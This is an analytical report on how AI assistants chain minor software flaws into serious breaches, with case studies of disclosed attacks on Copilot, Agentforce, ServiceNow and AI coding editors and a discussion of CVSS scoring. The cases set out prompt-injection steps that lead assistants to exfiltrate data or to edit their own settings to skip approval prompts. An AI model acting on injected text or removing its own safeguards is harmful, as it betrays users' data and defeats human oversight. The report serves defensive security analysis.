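# How AI components join minor software weaknesses into serious attacks, and what that means for severity scores

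## What it means for an AI component to join minor weaknesses

Many companies now build language models into the software people work with, such as help desks, mail programs and coding tools. An AI component consists of the model, the data it may read and the tools it may call. The ordinary software around it has the kinds of flaws that security teams have catalogued and rated for decades. An attacker who can influence the model's text can sometimes use it to get from one of those flaws to the next, so that several flaws with low ratings lead to a serious breach.

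Suppose a shop gives its support staff an AI assistant that reads customers' messages, drafts replies and can look up customer accounts. The assistant can show images in its answers, but only from a short list of sites the shop has approved. One of those sites, which belongs to a marketing firm, has an old page that forwards visitors to any address named in the link.

A reviewer who takes these facts one at a time will find little to worry about. The assistant is supposed to read messages and look up accounts, and staff could look up the accounts anyway. The list of approved image sites is a precaution. The forwarding page is a real but minor flaw, since it helps a scammer make a link look trustworthy but holds no customer data. Suppose, though, that a stranger sends a message containing instructions for the assistant. When a member of staff opens it, the assistant follows the instructions,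 looks up other customers' accounts, and requests an image from an address that contains their details. The address belongs to an approved site, so it passes the check. The site then forwards the request, including the details, to the stranger's server.

Every part except the forwarding page worked as its builders intended, and that page never accessed an account. The message gave the stranger influence, the account lookup supplied the data, and the image and the forwarding page provided a way to send it out. None of these parts could leak the data alone, and the breach would fail if any one of them were removed.

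### Weaknesses, vulnerabilities and chains

MITRE, the American non-profit organisation behind the two main catalogues of weaknesses and vulnerabilities, defines both terms in its *CWE Glossary*. A weakness is a condition in software, hardware or a service that could, under certain circumstances, help to introduce a vulnerability. A vulnerability is a flaw, resulting from a weakness, that someone can exploit to harm the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a component. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) lists types of mistake, while Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) lists specific flaws in specific products. CVE has one record for each publicly disclosed vulnerability, according to the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) glossary entry *Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE)*. For example, SQL injection has a CWE number, and an SQL injection flaw in one company's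 product gets a CVE number once it is public. The shop's account lookup would get neither, because it is working as designed.

A flaw of a kind known before language models is a legacy weakness. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026), in *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, trace eight such kinds from ordinary websites into applications with language models. Five of those eight, together with the open redirect, cover most of what a reader needs:

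- An open redirect is a page on a trusted site that forwards visitors to whatever address a link names, like the marketing firm's page above.
- In cross-site scripting (XSS), a site puts someone's text into a page without making it harmless, and visitors' browsers run it as code.
- In server-side request forgery (SSRF), an outsider gets a server to send requests to places that the server can reach and the outsider cannot, such as internal administration pages.
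- In cross-site request forgery (CSRF), a malicious page makes a logged-in user's browser send a request to another site, which takes it for the user's own wish.
- With a missing access check, an application hands a record to anyone who supplies its number, without asking whether that person may see it.
- In SQL injection, a user's input ends up inside a database query in such a way that the database runs part of it as a command.

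MITRE's *Chains and Composites* describes two ways that weaknesses can combine. A chain is a sequence of two or more separate weaknesses in which one, called "primary", directly creates the conditions that another, called "resultant", needs to become vulnerable. In the standard example, a program calculates how much memory it needs, but the result exceeds the largest number it can hold and wraps round to a small one. The program then sets aside too little memory, and data spills over the end. In a composite, all the weaknesses must be present at the same time, so a developer can remove the vulnerability by fixing any one of them. MITRE lists cross-site request forgery as a composite, although most people think of it as a single flaw.

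The shop's breach fits neither definition cleanly, because it runs in order, like a chain, and depends on every part, like a composite. The bigger difficulty is that most of its parts are not weaknesses. An attack through an AI component can use a flaw, then a permitted feature, then a behaviour of the model, and each is a link in the chain if it makes the next step usable. People miss links even among conventional flaws. MITRE notes that researchers sometimes look at only one weakness in a chain, and that two code scanners can report different parts of the same chain and both be correct.

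### What a severity score measures

The usual yardstick is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates the severity of a vulnerability from 0 to 10. The bands in NVD's *Vulnerability Metrics*, from the US government's National Vulnerability Database, are the same for versions 3 and 4 of the system. A score of 9.0 or more is critical, one from 7.0 to 8.9 is high, and one from 4.0 to 6.9 is medium. Anything lower, down to 0.1, is low.

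Severity describes only the flaw, while risk also depends on who might attack, what other defences are in place and what the owner would lose. NVD states that "CVSS is not a measure of risk". *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023), the official specification from FIRST, the non-profit that owns the system, does not score factors such as the number of customers affected, financial losses and reputational damage.

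The core of the system is the base score, which has two parts, exploitability and impact. Exploitability is how easily someone can use the flaw. Its metrics in NVD's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System Calculator* include where the attacker must be (across the internet, say, or at the machine), how complex the attack is, what privileges it requires, and whether another person has to do something first. Impact is how much the attack harms the confidentiality and integrity of data and the availability of the system. An analyst picks a value for each metric, and the vector is the short code that lists those values.

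A score for one flaw by itself is a component score. FIRST allows the impact half of the score to include harm to systems downstream of the vulnerable one, so a score for the forwarding page could in principle reflect the shop's lost customer records. But FIRST also tells analysts to keep to a reasonable final outcome that they are confident an attacker can achieve, and whoever scores the marketing firm's page probably doesn't know about the shop's assistant. Local circumstances belong in a separate set of environmental metrics, which FIRST leaves to the organisation that uses the software. NVD supplies only base metrics, so the score leaves out a flaw's surroundings unless that organisation adds them. Under CVSS, an analyst can give one chained score to several vulnerabilities used together, but permitted features are not vulnerabilities.

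### How text turns into action

A language model takes in text and produces more text, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. An application that uses one runs in a loop. It combines the developer's standing instructions with the user's request and any other text the task requires, such as an email, a web page or a database record, and passes everything to the model as a single stream. The model returns either an answer or a tool call, which names a tool and gives the values to run it with, in a format that other software can read. If it returns a tool call, the application runs the tool, adds the result to the stream and calls the model again, repeating this until the model returns an answer.

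Nothing in that stream forces the model to treat the developer's words differently from a stranger's. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains that the model only predicts the next token from all the text so far, with no built-in distinction between instructions and data. Developers train models to give priority to the developer's instructions, and they mark outside material as data. According to David C, both measures try to add a distinction that the technology itself lacks.

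Software at the far end of the loop acts on what the model produced. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian list database engines, command-running tools, internal interfaces and the user's browser. Programmers wrote many of these assuming that only their own code would call them, and such software often runs the model's values without checking them again.

Prompt injection is text that gets a model to follow an attacker's instructions in place of its user's or developer's. The attacker can type the text to the model directly or, in the indirect form, leave it in material that the model will read later. In David C's example, a recruiter uses a model to score CVs, and a candidate with no access to that system hides a line of text in a CV telling the model to approve it. MITRE's *CWE-1427*, the catalogue entry for this weakness, covers prompts that fail to separate a user's input from the developer's directions.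 MITRE cautions that the indirect form may have a different root cause, namely that the application built its prompt from a source it should not have trusted.

Security engineers had a name for the result long before language models. A confused deputy is a program that has legitimate privileges and is led to use them by someone who lacks them. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a compiler at the timesharing company Tymshare that had permission to write in a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. Users could name a file to receive debugging output. When one user named the billing file in that same directory, the compiler wrote over the company's billing records. MITRE's catalogue entry, *Unintended Proxy or Intermediary ('Confused Deputy')*, defines the fault as a product passing on a request without sufficiently preserving where it came from. An application that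 combines all its sources into one stream is already close to having this fault before anyone attacks it.

### What the model adds to a chain

A model can contribute three things to a chain, and they affect severity in different ways.

An AI component turns plain language into structured requests. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe work by Pedro and colleagues on chatbots that sit in front of a database. An outsider asks in ordinary words for the contents of a table, and the model writes a query that fetches them. The outsider doesn't need to know SQL, and a filter that searches the message for SQL will find none, because the model writes the query after the message has passed the filter. Prepared statements, the classic fix for SQL injection, set the structure of a query in advance and let users supply only the values. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian write that prepared statements remain necessary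 but are not enough where the model itself writes the structure.

A model can also carry an outsider's influence across trust boundaries, the points where data or requests pass between parts of a system that trust each other to different degrees. Snyk Labs, a security research group, reported a flaw in a small server that let AI assistants run commands for Amazon's cloud service. Anyone who could send requests to the server could insert a command of their own. Such servers often run on a developer's own machine, where outsiders can't reach them directly. But a coding assistant on that machine can reach the server, and it also reads files that outsiders may have written. A component score that counts the server's isolation as a protection does not account for this route.

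An attack that joins minor weaknesses can take days to have an effect. In a scenario that Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian constructed, a malicious page uses cross-site request forgery to write a false payment address into an assistant's long-term memory. The address has no effect until days later, when the user asks the assistant where to send money. Cross-site request forgery is an old technique, and the model reads no malicious instruction when the forgery takes place. It later reads the false address from a memory that it treats as reliable. An analyst who scored the forgery by its immediate effect would record one unauthorised change to a memory entry.

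An AI component can also give attackers access they would not otherwise have, because a tool runs with the permissions the developer gave the application, no matter whose words prompted the call. In the database example, the chatbot's account could read every table and run any kind of statement, so an anonymous visitor to the website effectively could too. With server-side request forgery, an attacker outside the network can send requests through a server inside it. How much access an attacker gains depends on the permissions the model was given, so two shops with the same assistant and the same forwarding page can stand to lose very different amounts.

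In CVSS terms, translation and boundary crossing mostly make a flaw easier to exploit, while borrowed access mostly raises its impact. All three occur in the invented shop. A stranger's message passes from a public inbox to an internal tool and becomes an account lookup, which runs with the staff's permission to view accounts.

### Whether the model is the flaw or the route to it

Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian concluded from cases like these in August 2026 that the model "does not usually introduce a new low-level vulnerability by itself". The flaw is still in the query, the web page or the missing check, and the model opens a new path to it. The harm therefore tends to match that of the old flaw, with exceptions such as the poisoned memory. The most important repairs also belong in the application, at the point where it acts on the model's output, because repairs there work whatever the model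 outputs. Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026) take a similar view in their survey of the field, *Shifting from Injection to Interaction*. They write that models "act as intermediaries that propagate and amplify legacy web vulnerabilities", and they group prompt injection with confused-deputy attacks.

The evidence for this is decent but narrower than the general wording suggests. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian base five of their eight classes of old flaw on documented cases and the other three on analogy. They tested one of those three, server-side request forgery, in an experiment where some models complied every time and others never did. They also exclude applications that run code written by the model, where it is harder to identify an existing flaw. Singh and colleagues matched ten well-known risks of language models to older classes of weakness, and searching for older counterparts tends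 to turn them up. Even so, they found no CWE counterpart for misinformation.

David C's post is the best statement of the rival reading, that susceptibility to prompt injection is itself the serious flaw and the other weaknesses are only routes for an attack. SQL injection can be fixed at its source because a database engine handles commands and data differently, and a programmer can make it keep them apart. A language model doesn't make that distinction, so prompt injection may never have a complete fix. David C therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable" deputy, unlike Hardy's compiler, which a programmer could have fixed. On this reading, the impact to plan for is the worst that an attacker could do with direct access to the model's tools.

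On this view, closing the forwarding page does little to protect the shop, because the stranger still steers the assistant and will look for another way to get data out. David C prefers a rule that came out of an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges drop to that party's. Under this rule, an assistant reading a stranger's message could not open other customers' accounts, so it would no longer matter much where its images came from.

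MITRE's catalogue partly supports both readings. It lists prompt injection separately, as a form of command injection, which supports the rival reading. But in the same entry MITRE says the weakness can come first or later in a chain, labels two of its example vulnerabilities as chains (one leads to server-side request forgery, the other to running the attacker's code), and calls the consequences "entirely contextual". Its illustrations range from an unwanted pirate poem to the takeover of a machine. That range makes a high score for susceptibility alone harder to justify, and David C's own measure of impact also depends on the tools.

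MITRE and David C disagree about the fix. MITRE rates cleaning user input as highly effective. David C warns that an attacker can rephrase an instruction in endless ways, so a filter for known bad phrases will fail. David C seems to be right about free text. The example fix in MITRE's entry accepts only input formatted as a catalogue number, which works for a field on a web form but not for an email.

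The readings differ on two cases. In the first, which Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian take from a public report, a shop's chatbot gave out other customers' email and delivery addresses to anyone who asked about an order number. The application never checked whose order it was, the numbers were easy to guess, and nothing limited how many a person could try. The mediation thesis is right about this case. The questions were close to ordinary customer enquiries, so a model with perfect resistance to prompt injection would probably have answered them too. A plain web form with the same missing check would have leaked the same records.

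The invented shop can illustrate the second if its assistant is allowed to send email to any address. The stranger then no longer needs the forwarding page. Every remaining step is a permitted feature or a behaviour of the model, so there is no legacy weakness to repair or rate. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian could reasonably reply that the application ought to check the model's requests before acting on them. But that check became necessary only when the shop added the model, so its absence was not already a minor flaw in an older component.

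## Disclosed chains in workplace assistants

Real products have contained chains much like the one in the invented shop. Between June 2025 and June 2026, security firms disclosed four in workplace assistants from Microsoft, Salesforce and ServiceNow, and the vendors have since fixed them all. Each chain has a published overall severity score, but nobody seems to have scored the links separately, so any rating for a single link is an estimate of what an attacker could have done with that link alone. The security firms sell security products and choose which findings to publicise, so their accounts are worth checking against the vendors' records.

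### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their mail, files, internal sites and chat history, and it adds what it finds to the model's prompt. Only employees can use it, but anyone can send an employee an email. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, explains how Aim Labs, a security research group, got private data out of Copilot with a single email. The attack used five links in this order:

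1. Copilot read email from strangers alongside the company's own documents. This was a permitted feature, and it let an outsider put text in front of the model. Microsoft's filter for injected instructions missed the email.
2. When an employee later asked a question that brought the email up, the model followed the instructions in it. It picked out the most sensitive item in its prompt and wrote it into a web address. This was a behaviour of the model.
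3. Copilot removes links to outside sites from its answers, but its filter missed a less common way of writing them. It had the same gap for images. This was a flaw, and because of it the address stayed in the answer.
4. The employee's browser loaded the image automatically, as browsers do. This was a permitted feature, and it spared the attacker from having to persuade anyone to click.
5. Copilot's page had a content security policy, a rule that let the browser load images only from a list of about thirty domains. One of them belonged to Microsoft Teams and hosted a service that would fetch any address it received. The browser sent its request to Teams, and Teams passed it on to the researchers' server with the private data still in the address.

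Two steps in this chain were legacy weaknesses, and neither looks alarming alone. The filter gap let Copilot show an outside link or image, which does no harm unless an attacker also controls what Copilot writes and can get private data into the URL. The Teams service would fetch an outside page, but that gave an attacker no access to anyone's mail or files. An analyst would probably have rated both weaknesses low, or medium at most. Reading incoming email and loading images are features, so nobody would have rated them at all.

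The model also followed instructions in the email, and the severity of that weakness is harder to rate. David C would rate it by everything Copilot can access. But an attacker with no way to get data out could only have distorted the answers an employee saw.

Commentators disagree about what kind of flaw the Teams service had. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, a blog commentary that shares Ravia's title, calls it an open redirect. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, an academic case study of the attack, class it as server-side request forgery. Server-side request forgery seems the better fit, because Ravia writes that a browser loading an image would not have followed a redirect, so the researchers needed a server that would make the request itself.

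The case is unusual, though, because Teams only had to reach the attacker's own server on the public internet, not an internal system. Teams was useful to the attacker because its domain was on Copilot's list, which someone reviewing Teams by itself would have had little reason to consider.

The AI component provided the whole route from the inbox to the browser. It carried a stranger's text into a session with an employee's permissions, selected the data and composed the address. Ravia compares the email to a program with few privileges that uses a more privileged program to reach protected files, which is another example of the confused deputy. He proposes a new name for the pattern, "LLM scope violation". Willison sees no need for a new name because he has seen the same basic problem in a dozen products. He attributes the problem to the same limitation of models that David C describes.

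Ravia's claim that EchoLeak was a first is a narrow one. In earlier attacks, Ravia writes, the user had to point the assistant at the malicious material, or the attacker could extract only restricted kinds of data. EchoLeak was new in how little the victim had to do. Although the attack is called "zero-click", the employee still has to ask Copilot a question for which it retrieves the email. Reddy and Gujral treat asking such questions as part of a normal working day, which seems fair.

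An attacker could have taken anything in the model's prompt, including the conversation so far and any documents Copilot had retrieved. GCVE's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2025), which reproduces the official record, lists a score of 9.3 (critical) from Microsoft and 7.5 (high) from NVD. The two organisations agree on exploitability, but only Microsoft counted harm beyond the vulnerable component and a small loss of integrity. The whole chain has one record, classified only as injection, which does not mention that a filter gap and a Teams service also played a part.

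Aim Labs reported the chain in January 2025. By Reddy and Gujral's timeline, Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, and it became public on 11 June. The official record does not identify which step in the chain Microsoft changed. Reddy and Gujral write that Copilot now strips embedded images and the less common kind of link from incoming outside material, and that Microsoft reportedly added options to restrict Copilot's use of outside communications in some settings. Ravia writes that Microsoft confirmed that no customers were affected, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA entered "none" for exploitation in the record.

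### SearchLeak

A year later, the security firm Varonis disclosed a second chain in Microsoft 365 Copilot, this time in its enterprise search page. In *SearchLeak* (2026), the attacker's text arrived in a link instead of an email. The search page takes its query from the web address, and Copilot followed any instructions in the query. When the victim clicked the link, which led to a genuine Microsoft site, Copilot began searching the victim's mail on the attacker's behalf.

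This first link looks a lot like cross-site request forgery, but it gives the attacker more freedom. A forged request to an ordinary page can only trigger the functions its programmers wrote, while an attacker who can send Copilot a query can ask in plain words for anything the victim has permission to see.

The second link was a race condition, a flaw in which the outcome depends on which of two processes acts first. Microsoft had a safeguard that turned any web code in Copilot's answers into harmless text, but it ran only once the answer was complete. The browser displayed the answer as it arrived, so it had already requested any image in the answer by the time the safeguard took effect.

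The browser would still load images only from approved domains, but the third link in the chain bypassed this restriction. Bing was an approved domain, and its image search fetches a picture from whatever address a user supplies. The request to the attacker's server came from Bing's own machines, which the browser's rule does not cover. Varonis calls this server-side request forgery, but the label fits about as loosely as it did for Teams, because Bing's image search is designed to fetch pictures this way.

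Varonis writes that each vulnerability alone "might seem manageable", and its account supports that. With only the first link, Copilot would search the victim's mail and show the results to the victim. The race condition is no use to an attacker who cannot influence the answer. Without the other two links, Bing's image search has no private data to pass on. According to Varonis, the AI component tied the three together by giving old kinds of bug a new way to be exploited in this setting.

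In the example Varonis published, the attacker obtains the title of an email, which can be serious because services often put security codes in the subject line. The longer list of exposed material, which includes message contents, meeting notes, salary information and acquisition plans, is a reasonable inference from what Copilot can search. The actual exposure depends on what each victim has access to.

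Microsoft's official advisory, *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), labels the flaw "Critical" but gives it a CVSS score of only 6.5, in the medium band. Anyone sorting by score would put it well below EchoLeak, even though the label suggests it is urgent. NVD scores it 7.5. According to the change history in CVEFeed's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), NVD's vector differs from Microsoft's only in assuming that the victim need not do anything. Microsoft was right, since nothing happens until the victim clicks. NVD's analysts added their vector on 8 June 2026, a week before Varonis published the details, when the public description was one sentence long.

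Microsoft scored EchoLeak 9.3 and SearchLeak 6.5. One point of the difference arises because SearchLeak requires a click. The rest comes from wider harm and a loss of integrity, which Microsoft counted only for EchoLeak. It is hard to see why Microsoft treated the two differently, since in both cases private data left Copilot through another Microsoft service.

Microsoft's advisory says that the flaw is fully mitigated, that customers don't need to do anything and that nobody exploited it. It classes the flaw as command injection, which points to the first link in the chain, but doesn't explain what Microsoft changed. Varonis had already found the same link in the consumer version of Copilot, and its researchers were surprised that it still worked in the enterprise version.

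### ForcedLeak

Salesforce's Agentforce is an assistant that works with a company's customer records. In September 2025 the security firm Noma disclosed a chain in it that began with a public web form. Many companies use Salesforce's Web-to-Lead feature, which turns strangers' form submissions into sales leads. *ForcedLeak* (Willison, 2025) describes how an attacker put instructions in the form and an employee later asked the assistant about that lead. The assistant then followed the instructions, collected the email addresses of other leads and put them in an image URL.

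Salesforce, like Microsoft, restricted the domains from which its pages could load images. One of the allowed domains had expired, and an attacker could have taken it over. The image requests would then have gone straight to the attacker, with no need for a forwarding service.

Most reviews would treat a lapsed domain on a list of allowed image sources as a minor maintenance problem. By itself, it lets the domain's new owner supply images to pages that request them. The web form and the assistant's access to leads were both working as intended. Noma, quoted in The Hacker News (2025), attributed the attack to a combination of weak checks on what enters the model's prompt, "overly permissive AI model behavior" and a way around the image rule. The first two are weaknesses in the AI component, which took text that a stranger had entered as data, treated it as an employee's request, and returned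 records that the stranger had no right to see.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed* gives the ForcedLeak chain a severity score of 9.4. The score was initially 9.1, according to Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data*. Both scores are in the critical band and close to EchoLeak's. ForcedLeak's score is harder to check than the others because Salesforce's *Security Advisories* has no entry for it up to early October 2025, so there is no vendor vector to compare it with.

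To stop data from leaving, Salesforce took back control of the expired domain and began to enforce a list of trusted addresses for anything its AI agents output. The enforcement started on 8 September 2025, according to TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI*. In a statement reported by The Hacker News, Salesforce described the list as a protection against malicious links that arise "through potential prompt injection". In other words, Salesforce expects that some injections will still succeed and wants to limit what they can do.

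In August 2025 Salesforce had also made its agents ask a person to confirm certain actions, such as resetting a password or updating a contact, to reduce the risk from prompt injection. Those confirmations would probably not have stopped ForcedLeak, because the attack changed no records and sent out only a request for a picture.

The published accounts describe what attackers could have done and report no theft. Salesforce Ben, a news site for Salesforce users, says only that organisations using Agentforce with the web form might have been affected.

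### The ServiceNow case

Companies use ServiceNow's platform for internal requests, such as support tickets and hardware orders. Its older chatbot, Virtual Agent, follows fixed workflows, and outside programs such as Slack can pass messages to it. When ServiceNow introduced AI agents, it added connections to the chatbot so that agents outside the platform could reach agents inside it. AppOmni, a firm that secures cloud software, found two flaws in these connections.

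ServiceNow had shipped the connections with the same secret credential for every customer. Anyone who learned it could talk to the chatbot of any customer whose connections were active, but only as an unknown outsider. The second flaw was in how the connections matched outsiders to accounts. Anyone with the credential could act as an employee by giving that employee's email address, without a password or second factor. An outsider could therefore talk to the chatbot as an administrator.

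Two permitted features turned this into a takeover. An internal workflow let the chatbot start any active AI agent for a user with the right permissions, even if the customer had never deployed that agent to a chat channel. ServiceNow also gave every customer a sample agent that could create records in any table. AppOmni's researcher, posing as an administrator, used that agent to create a new account with full administrative rights.

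The agent asked for confirmation before each change, but it asked within the same conversation, so the impostor could agree. Salesforce's confirmation prompts also help only if the legitimate user answers them.

The agent in this attack obeyed the person whom the platform had identified as an administrator. It read no hostile document, so this was not prompt injection in the sense of the other three attacks, and a model with perfect resistance to injected text would also have obeyed. The AI component gave the attacker a way to turn a plain request into database changes, with an administrator's permissions to make them.

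AppOmni judged that, without an agent, the two flaws carried a "relatively minimal" risk. At worst, an attacker could have sent support staff a deceptive message under a colleague's name, but could not have read the reply. With an agent available, the attacker could have taken control of the whole platform.

ServiceNow scored the vulnerability 9.3. The company's entry in MITRE's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026) rates every kind of harm as high, both to the platform and to systems beyond it. This score is not comparable to the 9.3 Microsoft gave EchoLeak, because ServiceNow used version 4 of CVSS. NVD's *CVE-2025-12420 Detail* shows that ServiceNow's score also includes a threat metric, which reflects that a working demonstration existed and no attacks had been reported. NVD has not published its own score.

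AppOmni reported the flaws on 23 October 2025, and a week later ServiceNow repaired most of the installations it hosts. It replaced the credentials, removed the sample agent, and issued updates for customers who run the software themselves. The Hacker News (2026) and CISA's entry in the official record both reported no evidence that anyone had exploited the vulnerability.

### Whether removing one link would have been enough

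Removing any one link would have stopped most of these attacks as published. Varonis argues explicitly that, in SearchLeak, the attacker could not influence the answer without the first link, the safeguard would neutralise the image without the race condition, and the browser would block the request without Bing. However, an attacker who loses one link may have a substitute, and some links are much easier to replace than others.

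EchoLeak is the most informative case because Ravia also describes weaker versions of it. The researchers first found a forwarding service in SharePoint that worked only if the employee accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. They also produced a version with an ordinary link that the employee would have to click. So if Microsoft had closed only the Teams service, or had only stopped images from loading, an attacker would have needed more help from the victim but could still have succeeded. Closing the filter gap for both links and images would have blocked every version that Ravia describes. Keeping strangers' email out of the prompt would also have blocked them all, though Reddy and Gujral concede that Copilot would then ignore some relevant information.

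Forwarding services seem to be the easiest links in these chains to replace. EchoLeak used Teams to forward its requests, and a year later SearchLeak used Bing, which was already on the list of image sources that Ravia published in 2025. Whatever Microsoft changed after the first disclosure, Copilot's page still allowed images from a domain that would fetch any address. Varonis now advises security teams to check their lists for such domains, which is a more durable fix than blocking one service at a time.

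Salesforce ended the published attack by taking back the expired domain, and enforcing the list blocks any address not on it. But TechNadu reports that administrators must add every outside domain their agents need. Each customer therefore maintains its own list, and domains on that list can expire.

AppOmni calls ServiceNow's repairs "point-in-time fixes". ServiceNow replaced the old credential, so knowing it no longer gives access, but customers can still build agents as powerful as the sample and connections as weak as the originals. AppOmni recommends requiring a second factor whenever the platform links an outsider to an account, which would have stopped the attack at the impersonation step.

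The fixes that Salesforce and ServiceNow have described restrict where output can go, who can give instructions, or which agents exist. None relies on the model to refuse malicious instructions. This matches Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian's advice to make fixes in the application.

### Minor flaws and serious ones

EchoLeak, SearchLeak and ForcedLeak are chains of minor flaws only if susceptibility to prompt injection is not itself a serious flaw. If David C is right, each had a serious flaw from the start, and the filter gaps and forwarding services only determined how the data got out. The official records tend to support that reading, since Microsoft filed EchoLeak under injection and SearchLeak under command injection, which makes each look like a single flaw rather than a chain.

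The estimates for the other links were also made in hindsight. A lapsed domain is easy to call minor once someone has explained what else the attack required, and there is no earlier rating from Salesforce for comparison. The three cases make it plausible that component scores would have understated the danger, but they cannot show by how much.

The ServiceNow case is different because its two flaws together let anyone on the internet impersonate any user, which most analysts would call serious whatever the chatbot could do. ServiceNow's description of the vulnerability covers the impersonation and does not mention AI agents. AppOmni's low estimate assumes a chatbot with no agents behind it, but the faulty connections came with the AI agents product and were meant to reach such agents. The case is better evidence that an agent can multiply the harm from a broken login than that trivial flaws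 can combine into a serious one.

| | EchoLeak | SearchLeak | ForcedLeak | ServiceNow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise Search | Salesforce Agentforce | ServiceNow Virtual Agent and AI agents |
| Flaws | Gap in link and image filter; Teams service that forwarded requests | Search query that Copilot obeyed; safeguard that ran too late; Bing service that forwarded requests | Expired domain on the list of image sources | Credential shared by all customers; account linking by email address alone |
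| Permitted features | Reading strangers' email; automatic image loading | Search across the victim's mail and files; automatic image loading | Public web form; access to leads; automatic image loading | Workflow that starts agents; sample agent that could create any record |
| Flaws rated alone (estimates) | Low to medium | Low to medium | Low | Minimal without an agent, according to AppOmni; serious by kind when combined |
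| What the AI component added | Carried a stranger's text into an employee's session and selected the data | Turned a link into a search with the victim's permissions | Treated form data as an employee's request | Turned an impostor's request into administrative changes |
| Result | Theft of data in the model's prompt | Theft of email titles, and potentially anything the victim could search | Theft of customer data | New administrator account |
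| Published score | 9.3 (Microsoft); 7.5 (NVD) | 6.5 (Microsoft); 7.5 (NVD) | 9.4, at first 9.1 | 9.3 in CVSS version 4 (ServiceNow) |
| Repair | Fix on Microsoft's servers, link not named | Fix on Microsoft's servers, link not named | Domain recovered; trusted addresses enforced | Credentials replaced; sample agent removed |
| Would removing one link have stopped it? | Yes for the filter gap; only partly for Teams or image loading | Yes, as published | Yes, as published | Yes, at the impersonation |
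| Real-world use | None found | None found | None reported | None found |

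## Disclosed chains in coding tools and build pipelines

The workplace assistants mostly leaked data. AI components for programmers can do more damage because they are built to write files, change settings and start programs. Many run inside an integrated development environment (IDE), the editor in which programmers write and test code. Others run in a build pipeline, the automatic steps that turn source code into installable software.

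Editors and pipelines have always started other programs. An editor may run a separate program to check code for errors, for example, and a settings file specifies which one. Nobody called this a flaw, since a person who could change the settings could usually run the program anyway. But once a model can write the settings file, anyone who can steer the model can choose the program, so the feature becomes a link in an attack chain even though the editor hasn't changed.

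### Assistants that change their own settings

In August 2025 the independent researcher Johann Rehberger published a report a day on security flaws in AI tools, mostly coding tools. *The Summer of Johann* (Willison, 2025) summarises the first fifteen, which cover products from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, GitHub and several smaller companies. Every attack started with prompt injection, and the same few kinds of step recurred in the rest of the chain.

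Some tools limited where data could go but approved whole domains on which anyone can rent server space. ForcedLeak depended on a similar gap, but it worked only after an approved domain had expired. Another tool required user approval for most commands but exempted a few that seemed harmless, some of which could send data off the machine.

The most instructive link is a change to the assistant's own settings. Coding assistants often ask for permission before doing anything risky, and this is the main protection against injected instructions. In the reports on Amp and GitHub Copilot, the model could edit a settings file without asking, and the new settings let it run further commands without asking either. The edit removed the protection that made the assistant's more dangerous tools acceptable, yet an analyst might reasonably rate it as minor because the assistant is meant to edit files.

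Rehberger calls the general pattern the "AI Kill Chain", in which prompt injection turns the model into a confused deputy that then calls tools automatically. Willison stresses the automatic tool calls, because the model can do much less harm if a person has to approve each step.

Vendors fixed some of these problems, but in what Willison calls "an alarming number of cases" they had not done so after 90 or 120 days. Willison guesses that most of the unfixed problems were ones that vendors could not fix without making the tool much less useful.

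### IDEsaster

Security researcher Ari Marzouk spent six months studying what AI components can do with the editors they are built into, and published the results in December 2025 under the name IDEsaster. The Hacker News (2025) reported more than 30 vulnerabilities, 24 of them with CVE numbers, in products including Cursor, Windsurf, Kiro, GitHub Copilot, Zed, Roo Code, Junie and Cline.

The chains have three links: prompt injection, for example through a web page or a project file; a tool call that runs without the user's approval; and an ordinary feature of the editor. In one group of attacks, the editor fetches a supporting file from the internet and sends private data in the request. In two others, the model changes editor or project settings, and the editor then runs a program the attacker chose.

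Marzouk says the makers of these tools "effectively ignore the base software" in their threat models, the lists of dangers they design against. They treat the editor's features as safe because those features have existed for years. Resilient Cyber, a podcast that interviewed Marzouk, attributes the problem to the base layer that many of these products share. That would explain how the same chain could work in competing companies' tools, and why Marzouk found that several chains affected every AI editor tested.

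Judging by the 24 CVE numbers, Marzouk was not exaggerating much. But many of them describe the same chain in different products, so the total is not a count of separate mistakes. One of the numbers, for GitHub Copilot, also appears in Rehberger's findings.

The attacks that run a program work only if the assistant is allowed to write files without asking the user, which was the default for files inside the project, according to The Hacker News. That default is a convenience in one product, and the setting that specifies which program to run is a feature of another, often from a different company. Neither company would have had much reason to give its own part a severity score.

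Vendors also recorded the same kind of chain in different ways. The data-stealing version has CVE numbers for Cursor, Roo Code and Junie but none for GitHub Copilot or Kiro. For Claude Code, Anthropic responded with a security warning. So a team that tracks only CVE numbers would miss the problem in some of its editors.

### Three flaws in Anthropic's Git server

Many AI components reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. An MCP server is a small program that offers a model a set of tools. Anthropic maintains a reference server for Git, the program most developers use to track changes to their code. Git tracks one folder at a time, and that folder is called a repository.

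In January 2026 the security startup Cyata disclosed three flaws in this server. Cyata's *How We Found Code Execution in Anthropic’s Official Git MCP Server* explains that an attacker could exploit each through prompt injection, without direct access to the victim's machine. All three are legacy weaknesses, in which the server accepted values from the model without checking them. The severity scores come from two Intruder pages on a vulnerability-tracking site, *CVE-2025-68143* (2025) and its companion page for the unchecked options, and from GCVE's *CVE-2025-68145* (2025).

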